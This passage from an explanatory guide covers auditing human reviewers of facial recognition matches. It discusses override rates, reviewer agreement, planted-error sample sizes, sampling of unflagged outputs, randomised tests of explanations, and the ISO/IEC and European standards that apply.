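Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), asks for two of these items in its human oversight guide: what the system proposed and what the person finally did. A draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, has sections on recording the input data, the reference database and the people who reviewed a remote identification. When harm is irreversible, the draft would also make the provider, not the operator, responsible for ensuring that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. That could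 be far longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum. Record-keeping is already a weak point in Britain, where the data protection regulator made 107 recommendations to five police forces, according to Local Government Lawyer.

The true outcome of each case is the hardest information to obtain. According to ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 6* (2012), an international standard for testing biometric systems in live use, testers generally don't know who each person really is. They can count how often the system accepts or rejects people, but they need extra observations to count its errors.

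Answers are also more likely to be missing when a reviewer rejects a match. An officer may discover that an accepted match was false by talking to the person, but when a reviewer rejects a genuine match, the person walks on and nobody finds out. Records that rely on follow-up will therefore contain some wrongly accepted matches and almost no wrongly rejected ones, which makes reviewers who reject too many matches look more accurate than they are. The form should allow "unknown" as an answer, and the operator should send a random sample of rejections to a trained examiner.

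### Override rate, agreement and time

The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that reviewers reject. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers reject, and *r* the share of correct outputs that they reject, then

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × r.

An operator can measure the left side without knowing anything on the right, so very different sites can report the same number. In this invented example, each site reviews 1,000 outputs.

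| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers reject | 8 | 8 |
| Correct outputs that reviewers reject | 10 | 9 |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers accept | 2 | 92 |

An auditor learns more from comparing override rates among reviewers at one site than from comparing rates across sites. A site with a good model and attentive reviewers can have the same low rate as a site with a poor model whose reviewers accept nearly everything. If the software assigns cases at random, reviewers at the same site should have similar rates, and someone who rejects 0.2% while everyone else rejects 2% deserves a closer look.

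Agreement between reviewers can look impressive for no good reason. If two people each accept 95% of cases and their answers are completely unrelated, they will still agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement of 95% between reviewers can give a kappa of only 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Even a high kappa doesn't show that reviewers are right, because the same lookalikes tend to fool different people.

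Time per case is useful for finding extremes. Nobody can compare two faces properly in half a second. But a quick rejection of an obvious mismatch may be good work, and a two-minute review may include a phone call. It also helps to check whether a reviewer slows down for difficult cases. Someone who spends four seconds on every pair, regardless of image quality, probably isn't adjusting to the evidence. If managers set a minimum time, some reviewers will simply leave the screen open for longer.

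### How many errors to plant

A planted error is a case that the operator knows is wrong and gives to a reviewer as a test. Reviewers' catch rate is the share of planted errors they reject. It directly measures how well they detect errors, while the override rate is only indirect evidence. Measuring the catch rate well takes many cases.

For a catch rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, at 95% confidence, the number of planted errors required is

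n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m².

To estimate a rate of about 80% to within five percentage points, the operator needs a sample of about 246 (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.05²). A margin of ten points requires 62, and a margin of three points requires 683.

A site that plants ten errors a week would take about six months to reach 246. If ten reviewers share them, each sees about 25, and each reviewer's measured catch rate is accurate only to within about 16 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a reviewer who misses almost everything, but not to rank the others.

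The formula assumes 246 separate cases. Showing the same three pairs of faces to 82 reviewers also produces 246 answers, but they mostly reflect how hard those three pairs are.

As when choosing reviewers, the operator must include genuine matches in the test as well, and report both results.

### Making planted errors realistic

Planted errors must be as hard to spot as the system's real mistakes. If the operator creates them by pairing random strangers, reviewers will reject nearly all of them and the catch rate will be misleadingly high.

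Even lookalikes that people have helped to choose may be too easy. Edakoth and colleagues compare their results with a standard face-matching test whose designers chose the pairs using an older algorithm, expert review and novices' ratings. People's sensitivity on that test was between 1.64 and 1.75, about the same as in the middle score band of the researchers' own experiment. Reviewers missed far fewer false matches in that band than in the top one. A site that tested its staff on the easier pairs might therefore report a catch rate of 90% when the true rate for its hardest errors was nearer 80%.

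An operator can adapt the method that Edakoth and colleagues used to choose their pairs:

1. Collect photographs of people whose identities are certain and who have agreed to this use.
2. Run the site's own algorithm on every pair, and keep the different people who score above the site's threshold.
3. Choose pairs so that their scores and image quality resemble those of real matches at the site.
4. Let the system generate its normal explanation for each pair.

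This requires a large collection when the threshold is strict. A collection of 2,000 people contains about two million pairs, so a false match rate of one in 100,000 would yield only about 20 false matches. Finding 246 would take roughly 7,000 people at that rate, or 22,000 at one in a million. Smaller operators may have to share a collection or ask the vendor for one, but they would still need to run their own algorithm on it.

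Reviewers who recognise a planted case as a test may take more care over it than over real cases, which would make the measured catch rate too high. Studio lighting, a missing case number or a face they saw last month could reveal the test. An operator can check for this by comparing the time reviewers spend on planted and ordinary cases with similar scores, and can make recognition less likely by using each pair only once.

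Planting too many errors also makes reviewers' work unlike their normal work. Suppose 1,000 matches contain 30 false ones, and the operator plants 250 more. The share of false matches rises from 3% to 22%, which may make reviewers more suspicious than usual. Spreading a small number of tests over many months avoids most of this effect.

AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately gives some wrong outputs to test whether people rely on it too much. It would allow this only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. This risk is serious for police alerts, because an officer may act within seconds, before a cancellation arrives. But reviewers in a test environment know they are being watched, so their catch rate there is probably the best they can do. For searches of stored images, where no one needs to act for hours, an operator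 could reasonably plant cases in the live queue if the software blocks any action on them and someone has tested the block.

### Checking the outputs that nobody flagged

The catch rate on the review queue does not include confident errors, because the review rule never sends them to reviewers. To measure them, the operator has to check a random sample of the outputs that were not flagged.

Suppose a door system produces 100,000 outputs a month and sends 2,000 of them to a guard. Of those, 200 are errors, and the guard catches 160, or 80%. An auditor checks 300 of the other 98,000 outputs and finds three errors. That 1% error rate suggests about 980 errors that no guard saw. Review would then catch 160 of about 1,180 errors, or 14%.

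Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, so the 95% interval for the unseen errors runs from about 200 to 2,800. Even at the bottom of that range, the guard would catch only about 40% of all errors.

As a rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/*n* at 95% confidence. For 300 cases, that upper limit is 1%, which again allows for 980 errors. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take a sample of about 3,000 cases with no errors.

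The auditor can learn more from the same effort by sampling some groups more heavily, such as images with tiny faces or those from a newly installed camera, and then weighting the results to match each group's real share of outputs. The person checking the sample should be better at the task than the regular reviewers, or should use other evidence, such as asking the employee whether they came in that morning. Otherwise the audit will miss many of the same lookalikes the reviewers missed.

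When a live watchlist system misses someone, it produces no output for reviewers to sample. A site can test for misses with a test crew, the ISO/IEC standard's term for people whose use of the system the testers control. Volunteers could be added to the watchlist and walk past the camera on an ordinary day. The standard warns that specially instructed volunteers may get different results from the public, so they should walk normally and not look for the camera. To find misses in video analytics, someone has to watch randomly chosen footage that raised no alert.

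### Testing the explanation's effect

None of these measures shows whether the explanation helps. Comparing reviewers' judgements before and after they see the explanation is a start, but they may also change their minds because they took a second look or because the score appeared at the same time. Even a faithful explanation might make no difference to their judgements, or make them worse.

A randomised trial can separate the explanation from everything else:

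1. Choose cases with known answers, both wrong outputs and genuine ones, and have the system generate its usual explanations for all of them.
2. For each reviewer, let the software choose at random which half of the cases will have an explanation. Each reviewer sees each case once, but across the group every case appears both ways.
3. Keep the images, score, threshold and time limit the same in both conditions.
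4. Count the errors that reviewers catch and the genuine outputs that they wrongly reject.

Here is an invented result, with 400 judgements in each cell.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 75% | 80% |
| Genuine outputs wrongly rejected | 10% | 18% |

Reviewers caught more errors with the explanation, as a vendor could truthfully advertise, but their sensitivity, which combines missed errors and wrongful rejections, fell from 1.96 to 1.76. The explanation made them more suspicious of all outputs and slightly worse at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. At the earlier costs of 100 units per missed error and 20 per wrongful rejection, mistakes in reviewing 1,000 outputs, 50 of them errors, would cost about 3,150 units without the explanation and 4,420 with it.

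The five-point rise in errors caught could also be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 80%, the trial would need about 1,100 judgements of wrong outputs in each condition. A site that can't collect that many could pool its results with other sites that use the same product.

It may be worth adding a third condition in which reviewers see a heat map taken from a different pair of faces. If they do just as well with the wrong map, the correct map's content isn't what helped them.

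### What the testing standards cover

Edakoth and colleagues point out that the best-known biometric testing standards, the ISO/IEC 19795 series, concentrate on algorithm accuracy and don't address human review. Part 6, the standard for live use mentioned above, tells testers to take account of staff such as examiners because they can affect the results, but its main measures are still the system's acceptance and rejection rates. Its status changed to "to be revised" in spring 2026.

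The ISO/IEC technical report *Information technology — Biometrics — Evaluation of examiner assisted biometric applications* (2015) discusses how to measure an examiner's accuracy, bias, confidence and speed, and how to test the examiner and the software together. However, it makes no specific recommendations and excludes non-expert operators, including many of the guards and shop staff who review matches.

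The main new standard for surveillance cameras is ISO/IEC 9868, *Information technology — Design, development, use and maintenance of biometric identification systems* (2025). It requires trained operators to decide whether the system's identifications are correct, and it requires further confirmation, such as an identity document check, when confidence in a match is low. It covers operational testing and internal audit, and includes an example audit report. It also recommends scores that operators can read as an expected rate of false identifications. In its example, a score of 10 means a 1% rate and 20 means 0.1%. The standard doesn't apply to one-to-one verification or to doors where people knowingly present their faces.

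A European draft on human oversight comes closest to the audit described here. Germany's standards body, DIN, issued its version as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The contents list includes testing for automation bias and, for remote identification, technical measures to prevent unreviewed results and mechanisms to keep reviewers independent. The section on independence could help settle what the AI Act means by two people checking a match "separately".

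The text may still change. DIN published the draft in August 2026 and set 7 October as the deadline for comments. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, introduced an exceptional procedure for AI standards under which a draft that passes this stage can skip the formal vote, with the comments held over for the next version. The draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so a security firm that buys a finished product may have to design much of its own audit. ISO/IEC is drafting more general guidance on human oversight in *Information technology* (2025), and the comment period in Germany ended in February 2026.
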